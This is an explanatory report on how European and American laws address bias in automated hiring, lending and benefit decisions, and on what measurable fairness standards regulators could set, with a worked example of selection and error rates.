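# Bias in automated decision systems: what laws require and what measurable fairness standards regulators could set

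## What is bias in an automated decision, and what does a measurable standard consist of?

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person, such as whether an employer interviews them, a bank lends to them, an insurer covers them or an agency pays them a benefit. Laws against discrimination apply to these decisions much as they apply to decisions by people, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require checks of the software itself for bias. Few of these laws specify what to measure or how large a difference between groups is too large.

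The hiring platform pymetrics, for example, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each job, it trained a model on the game play of at least 50 people already in that role and, for comparison, random profiles from its database. The model scored each new applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that passed through the platform between December 2018 and December 2022. It treats "do not recommend" as a rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. About 42% of applications received that result.

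A tool like this can reject people who would have done the job well, and can do so more often in one group than in another. Human recruiters have the same failings, but a recruiter works for one employer. 42 of the pymetrics models screened applicants for several companies, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by the others. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) describes a pending lawsuit over a different product, in which the plaintiff says that screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him.

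Regulators also worry that software will learn bias from its training data. The European Commission classes applicant-ranking tools as high-risk partly because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for instance by ranking women or candidates with disabilities low. Any model that learns from a firm's current staff may favor applicants who resemble them. When California adopted rules on hiring software, the California Civil Rights Council gave the example of a tool that rejects women because it imitates a mostly male workforce (*Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025).

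### A worked example

Employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so this invented example assumes we know who is qualified. A tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Of these, 500 in group A and 300 in group B are qualified for the job. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
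|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, selected | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 560 |
| All selected | 500 | 380 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the tool is meant to predict. In this example the property is being qualified, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, which is 50% in A and 38% in B. Dividing B's selection rate by A's gives an impact ratio of 0.76.

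The other two rates measure errors. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects, which is 100 of 500 in group A and 140 of 700 in group B, or 20% in both. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom it rejects, which is 100 of 500 in group A and 60 of 300 in group B, also 20% in both. Calculating either rate requires knowing who was actually qualified, which a list of decisions doesn't show.

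### Disparity, bias and discrimination

*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, makes a useful distinction between these words, which people often use interchangeably.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, such as the 12-percentage-point gap between 50% and 38%. A lending model that uses income will score two groups differently wherever their incomes differ, but that difference alone does not show whether something has gone wrong.

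Bias is a systematic distortion, and calling something distorted requires naming the standard it departs from. The tool in the example shows no bias when measured against accuracy, because its errors fall on both groups at the same rate, but it is biased when measured against a standard of equal selection rates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) includes unfairness in the definition, using "bias" for a systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage some people. The French usage, in which bias is a departure from a stated standard, seems better suited to regulation, since an auditor can check for that departure without first deciding what is fair.

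Audits with matched résumés, for example, apply the standard that a candidate's name should make no difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports such an audit of fourteen language models, with 24,024 paired postings for each. The direction of the bias reversed between models of 2023 and models of 2024, and only one of the fourteen favoured White-coded names. A regulator who assumed that bias always harms the historically disadvantaged group would have misjudged most of the models.

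Distortion can enter through the data, the model or the way people use the output. Flaws in the data are the most dangerous because they can corrupt the audit as well. Suppose the employer in the example counts as "qualified" anyone whom a past manager rated highly, and managers underrated 100 capable people in group B. Researchers call this kind of error label bias. Group B actually has 400 qualified applicants, but the tool has learned from the ratings, so it treats those 100 like unqualified applicants and selects only 20 of them. It selects 260 of the 400 in total, which makes group B's actual false negative rate 35%. An auditor who relies on the same ratings will still measure 20% and find the groups equal.

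Training a model to minimise average error favours the majority group, as Chhun and colleagues note, because mistakes about a small group barely change the average. Once the model is in use, its decisions can also shape the data used to train its successor. For example, people whom a lender rejects never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

Discrimination is a legal judgement about a disparity. It depends on the context, the harm and whether the law accepts the reason for the difference. Statistics can support that judgement but do not replace it. Grazioso and colleagues explain that in European law a disparity may require the employer to prove that no discrimination took place, but courts decide whether the disadvantage is serious enough to count and whether the employer has justified it.

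European law recognises direct and indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers both on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, including in recruitment. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of their origin. An employer who took ten points off every score in group B would be doing this. Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Nobody has to intend the disadvantage. Because the definition uses the word "would", it also allows a tool to be tested before it goes into use and anyone has suffered harm.

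The American counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact. The match is close but inexact, because disparate treatment turns on intent.

People who agree on the facts of the worked example can still judge it differently. Those who would attach liability only to intentional discrimination would not hold the employer liable, because the tool treats equally qualified people alike. Those who accept liability for unequal effects would require the employer to explain the 12-point gap, which it may well be able to do. Lowering the cut-off for group B is the obvious remedy, but it conflicts with the principle that lawyers call anti-classification. Under that principle, any difference in treatment based on a protected attribute is itself discriminatory, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025).

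### Why removing sex or race does not remove the gap

Hiding sex and race from the software would change nothing in the worked example, because the tool already behaves as it would without that information. The gap in selection rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

Proxies, which are features that correlate with a protected attribute, are a further problem in real tools. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that a name on a résumé may reveal sex by itself, while browsing history reveals it only in combination. In lending, ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can reveal race or sex, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's reliance on them is disparate treatment even if nobody gave it the protected attribute. If courts accepted that argument, the direct and indirect forms would be much harder to distinguish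 in software.

The games pymetrics used to assess job applicants contained no overt demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model it built. Bommasani and colleagues still found jobs in which the tool put Black or Asian applicants at a marked disadvantage. Their data do not establish whether proxies, real differences in the measured traits or something else caused those gaps.

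*PopResume* (2026) describes an attempt to separate such causes in résumé screeners built on language models. The method splits the effect of group membership on a score into a part that operates through job-relevant qualifications such as education and experience, a part that operates through proxies such as names and addresses, and a direct effect, which is whatever the other two parts don't explain. The résumés did not state the protected attributes, yet 49 of 80 test cases showed a direct effect. Some of that effect may come from cues that the method did not count as qualifications or proxies.

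Deleting every proxy also causes problems, because many proxies are useful. Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), observe that withholding such variables often removes criteria with a "demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision at hand". Chhun and colleagues report two examples from European guidance on car insurance that show where the law tries to draw the line. Insurers may not price by sex. They may price by engine size, although men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size bears directly on risk. They may not price by the driver's height, which tracks sex and has no objective link to accidents. Most features that a hiring model uses probably fall between these two examples in how directly they bear on the decision.

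### The six parts of a measurable standard

The legal definitions leave much open. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the standards that follow from indirect discrimination as open-ended and often difficult to apply. Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. The banks and insurers that the French supervisor consulted wanted more precision from the authorities, though Chhun and colleagues hold that nobody can fully standardise choices about measurement across contexts. A regulator in advance, or a judge afterwards, must settle six things before using a measurement to decide whether a system is acceptable.

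1. Which groups to compare, and within what pool. A tool may treat men and women alike overall and still disadvantage women under 25, so a standard has to say whether it covers combinations of attributes, and combinations quickly produce groups too small to measure. The pool matters just as much. Across all pymetrics applications the selection rate was 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then looked job by job, as American guidelines require, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could test. Pooling hides this, because jobs with small gaps dilute jobs with large ones.

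2. Which fairness metric to compute, meaning the formula that turns the decisions into a number. The worked example fails a test of equal selection rates and passes a test of equal error rates perfectly. Where base rates differ, a tool generally cannot satisfy all the main metrics together, so a standard that asks only for "no bias" leaves the outcome to whoever picks the formula. Even a single metric needs a form: the same gap is 12 percentage points as a difference and 0.76 as a ratio.

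3. What tolerance to allow, the largest gap that the standard accepts. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats impact ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, the example falls just short. The tool would have to select 400 people from group B instead of 380. Whether those 20 people mark a sensible boundary is a question about harm and cost, and no formula answers it.

4. What evidence to demand. Selection rates require only the decisions and each person's group. Error rates also require the truth about the people whom the tool rejected, and a lender, for example, observes repayment only on the loans it made. A standard therefore has to name the data, the way to estimate what is missing and the allowance for chance. It should also say who runs the test, since a vendor and an outside researcher can reach different conclusions from the same platform. Researchers from pymetrics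 had reported only the pooled results, which raised no concern.

5. Which justifications count. The employer in the example would say that the gap reflects qualifications, and the reply is only as good as the measure of "qualified". One way to build a justification into the arithmetic is to compare only people with the same education or credit history. That can be reasonable. It can also make a real disparity vanish, if the chosen variable is itself a proxy for the protected group, so the list of permitted variables is a legal and moral choice even when it looks like a technical one.

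6. What follows a failure. The result might be a written explanation, a search for a better model, a fine or a ban on the tool. Under Article 8 of the EU directive, a claimant who establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the other side, and the directive's preamble allows national rules to admit statistics as evidence. The choice of consequence feeds back into the tolerance. A strict tolerance does little damage when exceeding it only obliges the employer to explain the gap, but the same number is much harder to defend if it makes the tool unlawful outright.

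## What do European laws require providers to do about bias?

The European Union regulates biased software through two bodies of law. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, requires companies to test, correct and document their systems before anyone complains. Non-discrimination law, such as the race equality directive, forbids unjustified disadvantage, and courts and equality bodies apply it case by case. Neither specifies a fairness metric or how large a disparity is acceptable, and under the AI Act the company that built the system mostly chooses both.

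Under the Act, that company is the provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. In the pymetrics example, the platform would be the provider and the employers would be deployers. Most duties concerning bias fall on providers.

### Which systems are high-risk

Those duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include most automated decisions about people. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex III also includes targeted job advertisements, decisions on promotion and dismissal, eligibility for public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It doesn't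 include car insurance, so the high-risk rules don't apply to a premium based on engine size or the driver's height, though non-discrimination law still does.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Software that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The exception never covers systems that profile people, meaning they process personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, finances or similar traits. This should exclude nearly any tool that scores applicants or borrowers. However, the provider itself decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it does not need an authority's approval beforehand.

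### What the provider must test, correct and write down

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the result. Non-discrimination is one of those rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

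The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", which presumably means a limit on how often something may go wrong. The provider of the hiring tool in the worked example could decide in advance that the tool may reject at most 25% of qualified applicants in any group. The tool rejects 20% in both groups, so it would pass. Another provider could require an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and the same tool would fail because its ratio is 0.76. Both providers would comply with Article 9, as long as they could defend their choice as appropriate.

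Any risk that remains after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who makes that judgment, but before the system goes on sale it is usually the provider.

Article 10 requires providers that train models to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" any biases they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. For systems that don't involve training a model, these rules cover only the testing data.

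A provider can examine its data and still miss many problems. In the earlier example of label bias, the data set may be complete and perfectly representative of the applicants, so the provider will find the problem only if somebody asks whether the managers' ratings are reliable. Even data without such flaws doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because base rates may differ between groups.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article mentions bias only for systems that keep learning after release. Providers of these systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as happens when a lender's system learns only from the loans the lender approved.

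Annex IV of the AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to measure disparities in the decisions themselves. It requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", signed and dated test reports, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. But providers only have to record disparities, and a large recorded disparity does not in itself breach the Act.

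All these provisions set their requirements with adjectives such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "acceptable", and the choice seems deliberate. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026), Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer find that the Act mentions fairness in its preamble but imposes no fairness requirement on companies or systems. The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final text omits it. Davis and Schwemer expect that any meaning fairness acquires under the Act will come from technical standards or related duties such as non-discrimination.

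Finally, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself by reviewing its documentation, design process and quality management, then signs a declaration. Only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

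### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and companies would face much higher costs without them.

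Even after the delayed rules take effect, a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's text, the relevant date is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market, so a vendor can keep selling the same product to new customers. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore screen applicants for years without having to meet Articles 9 or 10. It is unclear how this applies to a vendor like pymetrics, which trained a new model for each job. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

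The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15 or the parts of Article 10 about examining data and correcting bias. They moved the permission to process sensitive data for detecting bias into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but this extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Small and mid-sized companies may now use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

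The amended Article 77 also changes how equality bodies, the national institutions that help victims of discrimination, obtain providers' documentation. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a handbook for these bodies, described their right to see this documentation as one of their two main tools, along with the right to request further tests. They must now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the provider if necessary. The authority now has an explicit duty to respond without undue delay and to cooperate, and equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

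### How a technical standard could fill the gap

A provider that wants to know what "appropriate measures" means can wait for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a recognised private body writes at the European Commission's request. For AI, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, is responsible for this work. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that it reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

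The standard is voluntary, and Mittelstadt points out that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but those who follow a harmonised standard don't have to interpret the law themselves. Most providers will probably use it, which makes it more important than its voluntary status implies.

Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, describes the draft as covering concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. The draft addresses bias from data and from algorithm design choices, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".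 This resembles the French supervisor's definition of bias as a departure from a stated standard, except that here the companies appear to write much of the standard themselves.

Napolitano describes what the draft would have a provider do:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article lists more grounds than the EU's equality directives do, among them language, property and birth.
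2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise all bias metrics at once.
3. Fix the tolerances before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

A provider that had already seen the results of the worked example would be tempted to report equal error rates and leave out the impact ratio. Under the draft, it would have to commit to a tolerance before knowing which metric would make the tool look better. It could still choose a very generous tolerance, because the draft, as Napolitano describes it, sets no upper limit.

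The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, whereas a conventional statistical test would presume that it is until there is enough evidence against it. A small sample therefore counts against the provider instead of protecting it. If the provider in the worked example had allowed a gap in selection rates of up to 15 percentage points, the measured gap of 12 points would be within that tolerance. But with 1,000 applicants in each group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 15.6 points (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), so the provider has not shown that the tool is acceptable. With 5,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the upper end falls to 13.6 points and the tool passes.

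The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. This is a serious weakness when labels are unreliable, as in the label-bias example, because only evidence of how people actually perform could expose errors in the labels.

The draft is also in some tension with the checklist that the European Commission intends to use when it reviews AI standards. Under that checklist, a standard should "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Yet two providers with identical tools could both follow the draft and reach opposite verdicts. Whether that makes the choice arbitrary depends on how demanding the duty to justify it turns out to be. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, one of its main complaints concerned the level of detail in the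 technical requirements.

### Who writes the standard and who sees the profile

Many critics object to giving private bodies this job. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards organisations seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, write that experts have no mandate to decide the contested questions themselves, but may never find consensus among groups with opposed interests. The resulting standard could also be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it has to cover. Yet Davis and Schmidt consider the policy easier to criticise than to replace. They also see advantages in standards, since specialists can revise a technical document faster than a parliament can amend a law, and companies gain legal certainty.

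The committee's membership is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21, and Euronews (2025) reported that 55% of them represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts may cover different people, because the questionnaire concerned experts in the committee's working groups. The committee does not publish its members' affiliations, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards.

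The Commission's control over the standards is also disputed. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards and could only decide whether to endorse them. Its later reply to the Ombudsman described more involvement. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and it has already found an international standard on AI management unsuitable for the Act because the standard rested on a different concept of risk. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object after a standard is published. All these checks apply to a text that others have drafted, and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

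Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to the Ombudsman's summary, it objected that the committee's members and minutes were not public and that large technology companies prevailed. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But she also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request two days later.

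In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once the Official Journal refers to them. People should therefore be able to read the rules for writing a bias profile. But only the provider and the authorities can see the profile of the tool used to reject them, and a more open committee would not change that. Napolitano objects that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable, so they cannot contest a poor choice.

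Providers could reply that profiles contain trade secrets, and that they would write less candidly if every profile could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. These concerns have some merit, but they justify withholding details of the model much more than withholding the name of the metric and the size of the tolerance, which a company could publish in one sentence.

Self-assessment makes the secrecy matter more. Mittelstadt calls it a weaker form of oversight than assessment by an outside body, so he wants equality bodies to use their access to documents actively. Authorities may receive few complaints even about a badly biased tool, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Unsafe products, by contrast, tend to injure people visibly. The usual defence of self-assessment, that EU product law has worked this way for decades with authorities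 stepping in when something goes wrong, may therefore be less convincing for bias.

### How courts and equality bodies judge a gap

The presumption of conformity protects a provider only under the AI Act. An employer whose software disadvantages women must still justify the disadvantage under non-discrimination law, even if the gap is within the tolerance in the provider's bias profile. Non-discrimination law already applies to both old and new systems.

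The Court of Justice has accepted statistics as evidence of discrimination for decades but has never adopted a general threshold. In *Enderby* (1993), a case about the pay of speech therapists, it left national courts to decide whether the figures cover enough people, whether they reflect chance or a short-term effect, and whether they appear significant overall. It probably came closest to judging a specific number in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). British workers then needed two years of service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought this difference did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met it. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period.

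The impact ratio in that case is 0.89, which would also pass the American four-fifths rule. The disparity looks larger when measured by failure rates, because women were 38% more likely than men to fail the condition. The Court did not specify which rates to compare. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters that a Bulgarian company had placed out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the Court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious.

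Other rulings help claimants who cannot see how a system makes decisions. None involved software, but they seem well suited to it. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements under criteria that its staff could not understand, and men earned almost 7% more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired instead, but a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. Under *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), claimants need not produce specific statistics that they cannot get or can get only with difficulty.

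Two equality bodies have applied this kind of reasoning to Facebook's algorithm for delivering job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex and examined who saw them. In France, women were 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics, according to Napolitano. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way, and the French equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025.

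Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French decision. It argued that its algorithms are designed to show advertisements to the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison has some basis, because men and women do apply for these jobs at different rates. But anyone can buy a magazine and see its advertisements, whereas an algorithm that learns from past clicks also withholds the advertisement from women who would have wanted the mechanic's job, so they never see the vacancy and can't apply.

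Both regulators reached their findings without using a numerical tolerance. If equal numbers of men and women used Facebook, the impact ratios would be about 0.08 for the teaching advertisement and 0.06 for the mechanic's, far below any proposed threshold. Judging case by case works well for gaps this large, but it gives much less guidance to a provider who wants to know before release whether an impact ratio of 0.85 is acceptable. It also depends on someone investigating, which in this case was a campaign group that could afford to buy advertisements in several countries. From December 2027, systems intended for placing targeted job advertisements will be high-risk under Annex III, though Meta might dispute that a general advertising system has that purpose.

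The United Kingdom has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, so in Great Britain the main law on biased software is the Equality Act 2010. Its definition of indirect discrimination closely follows the European one and also sets no numerical threshold. When *Seymour-Smith* returned to the British courts, the House of Lords held in 2000, by a majority, that the gap was large enough because it had lasted for years, but accepted the government's justification. In *Essop* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a civil service test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody could identify. It ruled that claimants need not explain why a test disadvantages their group, which should make opaque software easier to challenge. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they act. The Court of Appeal found in *Bridges*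 (2020) that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The police had no evidence of such bias, but they had not checked properly, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data secret.

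## What do American laws require, and how is that changing?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the main federal rules on biased software are its discrimination statutes. For decades, federal agencies used these statutes against unintended disparities. Since April 2025 the agencies have been abandoning that work, arguing that liability without intent is unlawful. But they cannot repeal the statutes, and private claimants and state governments can still enforce much of what the agencies have dropped.

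### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the law to a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The Court held both requirements unlawful, even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, because they disqualified Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and neither was significantly related to job performance.

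Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. In its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the resulting three steps and criticizes how the agencies have applied them.

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. In the worked example, a rejected applicant from group B would point to the selection rates of 50% and 38% and show that chance does not explain the difference. Comparing the make-up of a workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case against a salmon cannery that rested on the high share of nonwhite workers in the cannery jobs and the low share in the other jobs. The 1991 statute makes an exception where nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, which may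 help claimants against software that blends hundreds of features into one score.

2. The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might show that people with high scores do better work. A tool trained on managers' unfair ratings could pass this test too, because it predicts those ratings very well.

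3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that works equally well with a smaller gap, such as a different model.

A gap alone does not make a tool unlawful, and Title VII does not specify how large a gap is allowed. The 1991 amendments also bar employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs according to race or sex, which rules out the simplest remedy. The employer in the example could not lower the cut-off for group B alone and would have to change the test for everyone.

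A separate statute covers workers aged 40 and over. Under it, an employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age to justify a gap in outcomes between older and younger workers. The pending case against Workday, which sells screening software, relies largely on that statute. In 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can act as the employers' agent.

### Housing, lending and public services

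Liability for unintended effects has a different legal basis in each area, and the basis determines how much of it an agency can undo.

| Decision | Federal law | Basis for liability without intent | Can a private claimant rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | The statute, since 1991 | Yes |
| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act | A Supreme Court decision of 2015 | Yes |
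| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A regulation, until July 2026 | Disputed |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Title VI | Rules of individual agencies | No, since 2001 |

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also told courts to require claimants to trace a disparity to a specific policy. The act covers home loans as well as rentals and sales, so a claimant could still challenge a mortgage model for disparate impact, even though the same challenge might fail against a car loan model.

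Car loans and credit cards fall only under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against" an applicant and does not mention effects. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original rules under the act, found support for an effects test in the legislative history. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Board was right.

Title VI prohibits race discrimination in programmes that receive federal funding, which include many hospitals, universities and state benefit agencies. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private claimants have not been able to sue under Title VI over unintended discriminatory effects, so only the funding agencies could enforce rules against them. The Justice Department removed those rules from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Transportation Department did the same on 10 June 2026, according to HR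 Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026). When an agency removes these rules, people whom a benefits algorithm unintentionally disadvantages by race lose their only way to challenge it under Title VI.

### The federal withdrawal

President Trump began the withdrawal on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to make enforcing that liability a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

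On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that deletes the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The CFPB reasoned that the act lacks the effects-based language of other statutes (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026).

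Two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued over the rule on 27 May together with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that analyse lending models for bias. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that briefing will run to 12 January 2027 and predicts appeals after that. If the plaintiffs win, the ruling might still not affect loans made in the meantime, because ECOA protects lenders who followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

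On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, answered a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone. In its view, a disparate impact should matter only as a sign that the employer probably meant to discriminate. It would therefore make each of the three steps harder for claimants:

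- At the first step, the claimant would have to prove, from the first filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap and that outside factors or other practices did not.
- At the second, a practice would pass if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and other selection procedures are job-related.
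- At the third, the claimant would need particular evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective.

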